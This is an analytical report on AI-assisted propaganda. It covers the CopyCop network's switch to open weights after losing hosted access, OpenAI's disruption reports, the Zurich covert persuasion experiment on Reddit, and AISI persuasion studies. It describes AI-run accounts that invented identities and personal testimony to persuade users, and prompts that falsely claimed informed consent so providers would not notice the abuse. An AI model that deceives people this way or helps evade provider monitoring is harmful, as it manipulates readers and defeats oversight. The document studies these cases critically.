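By 2026 the supply of open models no longer depended on any one company. Icard and colleagues' experiments alone used models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba, and even OpenAI had published an open model. Versions with modified safeguards are just as easy to find. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of them. In its tests, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified models complied with substantially more.

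### What open weights added

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method for assessing marginal risk. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, judges how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

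The threat in CopyCop's case is a state-funded operator who wants hundreds of sites that pass for newspapers, so that an invented story seems to have several independent sources. Much of this risk existed before the network used open-weight models. Two of its greatest early successes, the Cartier story and a claim that President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid, date from late 2023. Several senior Republicans cited the yacht claim as a reason to stop funding Ukraine.

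VIGINUM found that platforms had suspended few of the throwaway accounts, even after journalists exposed dozens of them. Hosting companies blocked some sites, but the operators registered new ones. The network's difficulties in spring 2024 are the best sign that a hosted model service could hinder it, though only after months of use.

Comparing the three stages gives a rough measure of the added risk.

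| Ability | Copying articles | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a site with news | Yes | Yes, and faster at DCWeekly | Yes |
| Change an article's slant | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Translate sources | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, into more languages |
| Avoid obvious duplicates | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Keep going if an AI company objects | Yes, as it needed none | No | Yes |

The network gained nearly all its new abilities from the hosted model. Open weights mainly made it independent of the companies that had supplied those abilities, possibly with some loss of quality. The operators' ambitions may explain the extra languages, since hosted models could also write Turkish and Swahili.

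Defenders will find it hard to counter that independence directly, because Meta cannot withdraw Llama 3. The earlier cost model predicted this kind of switch, since even light monitoring can make an open model of similar quality cheaper. Defenders can still target the rest of the operation. All 84 of the French sites that Icard and colleagues studied have shut down, and the leaked instructions made the network easier to expose. But the operators keep registering new sites, some of which mirror others so that a story stays available if one site goes offline.

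The largest uncertainty is what the GRU would have done without open weights. It might have bought access to Western services through intermediaries, used a Russian or Chinese service, or paid people to rewrite articles. Each seems within the means of a military intelligence agency, which counts against the claim that CopyCop could not have operated without open weights. The part of premise 3 about irreversibility is much better supported.

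The filler has few readers, but it could be valuable even if no person read it. Recorded Future warns that large amounts of pro-Russian text can influence chatbots that search the web or learn from it, and Dougan described this as a goal in January 2025. A chatbot might treat the same claim on several CopyCop sites as independent confirmation. If this works, a private model that produces text without limit would add more risk than the table shows.

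### The case for open weights

The case for open weights starts with how little withholding Llama 3 would have achieved here. CopyCop already had a large audience and a rich sponsor, and its main difficulty was getting its invented stories in front of people. It paid The South African €620 to place a single article, far more than writing one could plausibly have cost. Exposing paid placements, fake accounts and front companies would hurt the network whichever model it used. Withholding the weights would have denied them to every honest user while only inconveniencing the GRU.

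Those honest users gain things that a hosted service may not provide. Kapoor and colleagues point to work on adapting models to languages that the original developers served poorly, and to researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including abusively. The investigation of CopyCop also depended on open weights, because Icard and colleagues could download the suspected models, including the uncensored ones, and test them.

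Open weights also protect against a different way of distorting what people believe. If most people wrote and searched with the models of two or three companies, the owners, or a government with power over them, could slant what billions of people read without setting up fake newspapers. Anyone who distrusts a company's model can switch to an open one. Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on a few models to the computer industry's reliance on Intel and ARM chips, which made the Meltdown and Spectre flaws of 2018 a security problem for much of the world.

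### The case against

Opponents of open release can point to the spring of 2024, when CopyCop could no longer rely on Western AI services and had to ask the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for money and equipment. Hosted access is supposed to create this kind of obstacle, but freely available weights made it much easier to overcome. Without them, the GRU would have had to train a model, steal one or find another provider that might also cut it off. Instead, the network got a model that no company could monitor or switch off.

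CopyCop may also be a poor guide to how much open weights help smaller propagandists. A marketing firm that sells fake reviews and political smears has no spy agency to pay for a way around a ban, so it gains far more from open weights than the GRU does. Its campaigns also attract less scrutiny. Researchers know so much about CopyCop partly because it is large, careless and of interest to several governments.

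The marginal-risk method also has a weakness. Each new open model adds little to the ones before it, so every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference. Yet together, many such releases can take attackers from clumsy paragraphs to fluent conversation. A fair assessment would also compare the whole supply of open models with a world in which the leading developers had all kept their weights private. That comparison is much less favourable to openness, but it is also much harder to make because nobody has observed such a world.

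CopyCop used its models for fairly undemanding work, and did it badly. A better open model would follow its instructions without leaving them in the published articles, which would deprive investigators of their best evidence. It could also do more than reword the news. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, researchers trained small open models to persuade people in conversation, a use that CopyCop's filler articles do not test. The case against open weights is therefore stronger for future models than for the one CopyCop probably used, but weights published today will still be available if these fears turn out to be right.

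## Influence operations caught using ChatGPT

CopyCop's operators moved to their own server, but many propagandists still use ChatGPT, where OpenAI can read their requests. OpenAI began publishing reports on abusive customers in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These included scams, attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations, and influence operations. The influence operations test premise 2, that producing text is what limits attackers, because OpenAI can match the text operators generated with online posts and check how many people saw them.

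OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) was its first report on such operations. It covered two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and concluded that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased their audiences. Stoic, a political marketing company, ran the Israeli operation. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts linked to Stoic, but only about 500 accounts followed its Facebook pages, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

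OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution. An operation at level 1 stays within a single community or platform. At level 3 it has spread to several communities on several platforms, at level 4 it has reached the mainstream media, and at level 6 it has triggered a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2. The scale measures how far a message travels, so even a high score doesn't show that anyone believed it.

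### Seven posts from one prompt

Rybar is a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write posts for Rybar in Russian, English and Spanish. The main user also generated batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In two cases, one Telegram account quoted another, so two separate sources seemed to agree when ChatGPT had written both posts.

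The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. These included running social media accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. In Musser's cost model, a usable post from a fairly reliable language model costs roughly ten cents, so that budget would pay for up to about six million posts a year. Most of the money was presumably meant for local agents, events and placements. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the plans.

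OpenAI traced these accounts' output by searching online for exact matches, but it does not explain what first drew its attention to the accounts. One prompt had produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

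This is close to a controlled comparison, since the same model wrote both tweets for the same user in one batch. The popular tweet had about 2,600 times as many views, but its account had about 725 times as many followers, so it had less than four times as many views per follower. Audience size explains most of the gap in views, and the wording of the tweets may explain some of the rest.

At 57 views per tweet, the smaller account would have needed about 2,600 tweets to collect 150,000 views. A model could write those for a few hundred dollars, but mostly the same people would see them. To reach new people, the operator would need many more accounts with their own followers, or one large account. OpenAI placed Rybar at the top of level 3 mainly because it already had such accounts.

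### A think tank filled with copied articles

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed an operation involving the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI found the institute's website while investigating machine-written social media posts. The people behind the posts, who very likely worked from Russia, had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to their nationality. They hardly needed a model to write the institute's articles, but they used ChatGPT to advertise them on five platforms and to write replies to real Substack users, usually with a request to follow the institute.

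ChatGPT had not written the articles themselves. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some of them credited to the wrong author. For example, an article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site also published reports based on its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. One report mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had failed to translate the Russian word for "traffic light".

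The institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

Most of the institute's posts attracted few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. The operators also used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, some of which promoted the institute. The operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of level 3. The institute could get articles for free by copying them, as DCWeekly could before it adopted a language model, but it lacked readers and a reputation, and it tried to borrow the reputation of real scholars.

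### Reports to superiors

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and a separate Iranian one. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with the region. They hired salaried researchers under the false name Mia Clark, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre. The centre's staff appear to have written most of its content themselves, without knowing they worked for Russians.

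The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Those reports mentioned the centre and so revealed it to OpenAI. The operators also generated fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

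Coverage of OpenAI's report includes no audience figures for the centre's own articles. The campaign's best-documented success came from a different tactic. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

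The operators claimed a similar success in Ecuador. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom writes in *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* that they reported using a fake email address to persuade schools to hold ceremonies of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the military company Blackwater. OpenAI found matching stories in Ecuador's media and a denial from the education ministry.

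According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI rated the campaign at level 5, higher than any earlier operation, because politicians in several countries had probably commented on its stories. The Peruvian story needed very little text and spread because schools obeyed an email and journalists found the result newsworthy.

The rating is open to some doubt. In other reports, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The school event and the Polish politician's response are on public record, but the evidence that the Russians caused them comes partly from their own boasts.

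Other operators also used ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts it linked to China that asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports. This probably saved the operators time, but voters don't read such reports. The requests also gave OpenAI a description of the operation in the operators' own words. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators had used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that it had helped get them caught.

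### The false journalists

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT mainly to get their work published. They invented seven journalists, some with matching social media accounts. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, they asked ChatGPT to compare each draft with a publication's submission rules and suggest edits. They then asked it to write an email pitching the article to the editor, and could easily repeat the process for the next outlet.

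OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets published or syndicated under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The accounts' users wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Instagram's transparency page placed the account of one persona, an "American freelance writer" called Ervin B. Hoskins, in Iran.

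The outlets varied in how closely they checked contributors. Middle East Monitor, a London publication with nearly two million Facebook followers, ran at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. Another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review. The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, ran one article that came through PeaceVoice, a syndicator it had trusted for years, without checking who had written it.

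None of the known outlets was a major news organisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. An outlet's following is only a rough upper limit on how many people read an article, and most followers may never have seen these. OpenAI could not establish that Iran's government was responsible. It thought the activity looked like a campaign run by a commercial firm for hire.

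The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Two smaller operations in OpenAI's February report show the same difference. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and the other promoted Russia in Africa under the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who appears not to exist.

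| Operation | Response on its own accounts and pages | Placement in other people's outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian false journalists | Likes, views and replies in single or double digits | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Rudnev campaign | Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions | Some articles on regional news sites in Argentina |
| "Manuel Godsin" | Its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers | Long articles on a range of African news sites |

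Each row compares two kinds of work by the same people using the same model, so better writing tools can't explain the difference in reach. The operations reached more people when they relied on an audience someone else had built.

### Whether text is the bottleneck

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the general argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before OpenAI published any of these reports. They considered the fears that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to individuals.

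On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already contains far more false material than anyone reads. In the wealthy democracies where most of the evidence comes from, the average person sees little misinformation, while a small and strongly partisan minority consumes a lot. That minority can already find plenty, and everyone else has no particular reason to look for it. Producing more misinformation should therefore change consumption very little.

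They thought better quality would also make little difference, because propagandists could already produce convincing fakes with ordinary tools and often succeeded with crude ones. A personalised message still has to reach its target, and research on targeted political advertising has generally found small effects.

A Chinese police operation described in OpenAI's February report produced many posts, but few of them drew much engagement. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one status report, 300 people in a single province were working on them. Another listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or under three in a thousand, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The unit had no obvious reason to understate its success to its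 superiors.

The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead. The user also said that teams in the province had tried open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The operation had plenty of staff and other ways to produce text, but none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found from what appeared to be the campaign had more than four views.

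The best reply to Simon, Altay and Mercier is that text can help an operator get distribution. An editor who would reject a clumsy article may accept a fluent one, which then reaches readers who were not looking for propaganda. Suppose an operator pitches 100 articles to small news sites, and ChatGPT's editing raises the share accepted from 2% to 10%. The sites then publish ten of the operator's articles instead of two, although their audiences are no larger than before.

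Linvill thinks ChatGPT helped the Iranian operators write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He said a similar operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier. Nobody outside the operation knows how many pitches failed, or how many would have succeeded without the model, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The Russians solved the same problem in Latin America by paying local researchers, so a language model may matter most to groups that cannot afford to hire fluent writers. OpenAI compared the Russians' centre to a 2020 Russian operation that had posed as an independent news outlet.

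Premise 2 is weak for mass posting, because an operator can post far more without reaching more readers. It is stronger for articles that have to pass an editor, because good writing is one of the things an outsider needs to get published. It may also be stronger for conversation, since a chatbot that gets a stranger to reply already has that person's attention.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

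Some evidence of machine-made propaganda does not depend on OpenAI's records. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had developed a system that collects people's social media data, builds profiles of them, and uses DeepSeek's model to write tailored messages for realistic false personas. The company had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The researchers also linked it to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy disputed this account.

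The documents are better evidence of what the company was trying to build than of what it achieved, because they don't record whether the messages changed anyone's mind. But they suggest that at least one developer saw finding the right people to target as part of the task. They also describe a kind of operation that OpenAI would probably never see, because the text comes from a model it doesn't host.

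### What OpenAI's reports leave out

OpenAI can only report the influence operations it catches, and careless ones are easier to catch. Suppose 50 careless and 50 careful groups use ChatGPT for propaganda, and OpenAI detects 80% of the careless groups and 10% of the careful ones. It would catch 40 careless groups and five careful ones, so 89% of the groups it caught would be careless, compared with half of all the groups. If careful groups also reach more people, the published cases make propaganda look less effective than it is.

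OpenAI may see only part of a campaign, even when it catches the group behind it. It noted in October 2025 that operators increasingly seemed to use several AI models. A group might plan its campaign with ChatGPT, write its posts with another company's service and make videos with a third. Groups like CopyCop that run their own models may not appear in any company's records.

OpenAI also decides which cases to publish and how much to disclose. In October 2026 it did not say how many accounts it had banned or name the outlets that had run the Iranian articles. It does not publish a random sample of its investigations, so the rise in its highest rating from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026 is not proof that operations became more effective. OpenAI may have become better at detecting ambitious campaigns, or more likely to write about them.

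OpenAI has commercial reasons to emphasise its success in catching propagandists and the small audiences they reached. It also relies on monitoring, rather than tests before release, to deal with the risk of persuasion, so evidence that monitoring works supports its policy. Outsiders have confirmed parts of the reports. NBC News counted the articles in Middle East Monitor, and the Council on Foreign Relations could ask its own experts about the Burke Institute. But outsiders cannot inspect the prompts or the investigations that OpenAI chose not to publish.

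## The covert persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

OpenAI can count how many people saw a propagandist's posts, but it can't tell whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure this on r/ChangeMyView by having AI-run accounts argue with people who did not know they were in an experiment. After a public outcry, the researchers agreed not to publish their results, so the case raises the question of when to withhold a paper rather than a model.

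### What the accounts did

r/ChangeMyView is a section of the discussion site Reddit with almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and anyone who replies directly must challenge at least part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics. The researchers used deltas as their measure of persuasion.

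The draft paper on the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a mostly automated process. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. For each post, models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the experiment's accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

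| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised AI | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from their last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, with a model trained further on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
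| Human users | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2–3% |

The accounts often invented a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The researchers used Meta's open Llama 3.1 and two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for guessing users' personal details falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A host would therefore have had trouble recognising the abuse.

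### How far to trust the results

The draft's main claim is that the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people. This may be too high, because the researchers discarded every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas on those 478 posts. If the deleted posts produced none, the rate across all 1,061 was 6.6%, about two and a half times the human rate of 2.7%. The Decoder gives final totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a similar rate of 7.7%. The draft does not specify whether the researchers also removed deleted posts from the human figure. If they did, their comparison is fairer than this calculation suggests.

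The comparison with people has another weakness. The researchers assigned posts at random to the three AI conditions, but human users chose which posts to answer, and many presumably wrote their replies in a hurry. The AI accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts. Hasty human replies can't explain the whole gap, though, because the personalised condition also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

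It is also unclear what a delta measures. Awarding one takes little effort, and nobody checked whether the poster still held the new view a week later. People who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments, unlike most targets of propaganda. In *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) add that the researchers did not control for other bots on the forum, so some of the accounts that the models persuaded may also have been bots.

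The comparison between the generic and personalised conditions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Profiling users made almost no difference. In experiments with consenting participants, Hackenburg and Tappin likewise found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model.

On the whole, the experiment supports premise 1, that a model makes deceptive text cheaper or more persuasive, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

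### How it came out

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and asked to inform the members. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers refused the moderators' request that they apologise and not publish.

The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the importance of its insights. On 26 April the moderators told the subreddit's members about the experiment but did not name the researchers.

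Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

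The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The committee has since promised stricter reviews and said it will consult online communities before such experiments.

### Invented experience

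With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the accounts' comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, in 42.9% of comments. They referred to the identity of the person they were addressing in 46.1%, and did at least one of these in 67.2%. The 46.1% figure probably overstates how often they targeted an individual, because the published examples include general mentions of teenagers and American tourists.

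| Appeal to authority | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Personal experience | 64.7% |
| What society expects or believes | 15.5% |
| Position in an institution | 6.5% |
| Formal credentials | 3.9% |
| The forum's own rules | 0.1% |

The appeals to personal experience are the most troubling, because a language model has no life experiences to recount. If the labels are right, 991 comments contained made-up testimony. Readers can't check a stranger's account of their own past the way they can look up a law the stranger cites.

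Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement or correction in 93.3% of comments, which they consider part of a distinctive machine style. A simpler explanation is that the forum's rules require direct replies to disagree. The comments also conceded a point or partly agreed in 72.6% of cases, which may have helped them more than disagreeing did. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia (2026) examined 3,051 debates on the same forum and found that concession and empathy predicted a change of view, while direct challenges predicted the opposite.

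Nobody has established whether the false identities won more deltas than honest arguments would have. The archive does not record which condition produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the tactics with the deltas.

### Whether to publish

The moderators argued against publication mainly because they feared it would encourage other researchers to experiment on online communities without consent. Refusing to publish a paper penalizes the people who wrote it, but it may also protect other researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) warned that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest, and urged ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant.

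On the other hand, suppressing the paper could not undo whatever harm the experiment had caused the forum's users, and it gave up much of the benefit of the research. It also left the results unchecked. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online, so anyone can still quote its claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people, but no reviewer has made the researchers account for the deleted posts.

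The researchers also argued that they could not have learned this in any other way. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes their view that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. This is partly true, but other researchers have come fairly close while still obtaining consent:

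- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part without being told whether their partner was a person or a model.
- In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the model had a secret incentive, which the researchers revealed to participants at the end.
- For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that they might see inaccurate information, and corrected the false claims before they left.

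None of these reproduces a forum where nobody suspects they are being studied. But they weaken the case for experimenting on people without consent, especially since the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked.

Another reason to suppress the paper is that it could serve as a manual for propagandists, which would make it an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The added danger seems small. The method needed only widely available models and ordinary programming, so most people able to use it could have designed it themselves, and the draft already describes each step. The profiling, its most sinister component, barely helped. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts in the first two weeks. Propagandists might learn more from how the other 13 survived, but a careful paper could leave that out.

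The case for suppressing this paper therefore depends mostly on how the researchers treated people. The case for withholding a method that was hard to invent and easy to copy would be much stronger, even if the study had been ethical. The archive was a reasonable compromise. It let others study the accounts' tactics, and it came from the community's moderators rather than the researchers who had deceived them.

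### From single accounts to swarms

The 1,532 archived comments from the Zurich accounts covered 1,515 discussions, so two accounts rarely appeared in the same one. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive accounts were individually. In the version of their article that *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues are concerned about what happens when many such accounts seem to agree.

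They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They think one operator could run thousands of these personas. The agents would find receptive communities, join them, make the same claim in each community's style and like one another's posts. It would look to readers as if people who normally disagree had reached the same conclusion independently. Some readers would then repeat the claim themselves.

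Apparent independence matters because readers treat each independent witness as further evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a council rigged a vote, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader also assumes that an honest witness is twice as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false. Each independent witness then doubles the odds, so after three they are 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. But if one operator runs all three accounts and would have made the accusation whether or not it was true, the posts are not evidence, and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%.

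Schroeder and colleagues do not estimate how many agents it takes to create a false consensus. Three might be enough in a small discussion, but shifting a national debate would presumably take far more. If an operator lost accounts at the same rate as the Zurich researchers, it would have to open about 2,600 to keep 1,000. Coordination might also make the accounts easier to catch, since platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

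Much of the warning is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues point to laboratory studies in which models changed firmly held beliefs, deepfakes in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Russian network called Pravda that seems to publish mainly so that AI companies will train their models on its articles. These are parts of the threat, but none is an autonomous swarm that fabricated a consensus. Schroeder and colleagues expect any harm to democracy to depend on how platforms rank posts and which content earns money. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

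Most of their proposed defences target behaviour, identity and money instead of trying to judge whether each post is true:

- Platforms would continuously look for suspicious coordination, subject to public audits, and test their detectors on simulated networks of AI agents.
- Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm.
- Accounts would carry stronger evidence that a person runs them, while still allowing people to post anonymously.
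- Universities and civil society groups would share evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory".
- Platforms would stop paying for content that swarms spread, and governments would try to disrupt the market for manipulation services.

Schroeder and colleagues accept that attackers will adapt, for example by training swarms to imitate real grassroots campaigns. They aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. Some defences carry their own risks. Identity checks could expose dissidents who rely on anonymity, and many people have no official identification. Schroeder and colleagues are most wary of letting AI agents post clearly labelled replies to propaganda, because a government could use such a system to promote itself or suppress dissent.

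They note that open releases make these campaigns easier, but their proposals would work much the same way against an attacker who used a hosted model. They also want leading laboratories to run standard persuasiveness tests on their models. A test in which one model talks to one person would miss false consensus, which depends on many accounts that appear unrelated.

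## The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on how persuasive models are

The Zurich researchers never published their paper, so the best measurements of machine persuasion come from experiments on people who had agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the largest of these with several universities. The results bear mainly on premise 1, that a model makes deceptive text cheaper or more persuasive. They also show how close a small model that anyone can download comes to being as persuasive as a large one kept on its developer's servers.

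Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political positions in three experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, many of whom took part more than once. Participants in the main group rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so averages of 58 in the main group and 49 in the control group would give an effect of 9 points. Participants needed to complete only two rounds to be paid, but on average they completed seven, which took nine minutes.

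### Conversations and written messages

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. The paper reports the advantages of conversation as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is closer to 48% of 6.1.

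The team contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later.

| What people had seen from GPT-4o | Effect at once | Effect after a month | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation on one of ten issues | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| Conversation on one of a much wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Written message on one of the ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that over a third of a conversation's effect lasted a month, but by then conversation had lost almost all of its lead over the written message. The estimate for the message is imprecise (1.5 to 4.5 points), so conversation may still have been somewhat better. Still, a propagandist who needs changes of opinion to last until polling day may gain little from holding thousands of chats instead of publishing thousands of articles, which are much easier to put in front of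 people.

### Size, personal details and facts

Larger models were generally more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters, scored 1.2 points, while Meta's largest Llama scored 8.7.

The pattern did not hold among models that companies had post-trained themselves for public release. Post-training is further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves. GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, but it scored 10.5 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was presumably the same size, scored only 8.6. OpenAI's changes to post-training over seven months had therefore added about as much as the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in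 computing power.

Personal details helped much less. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also their age, gender, education and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method of using the details added a full point.

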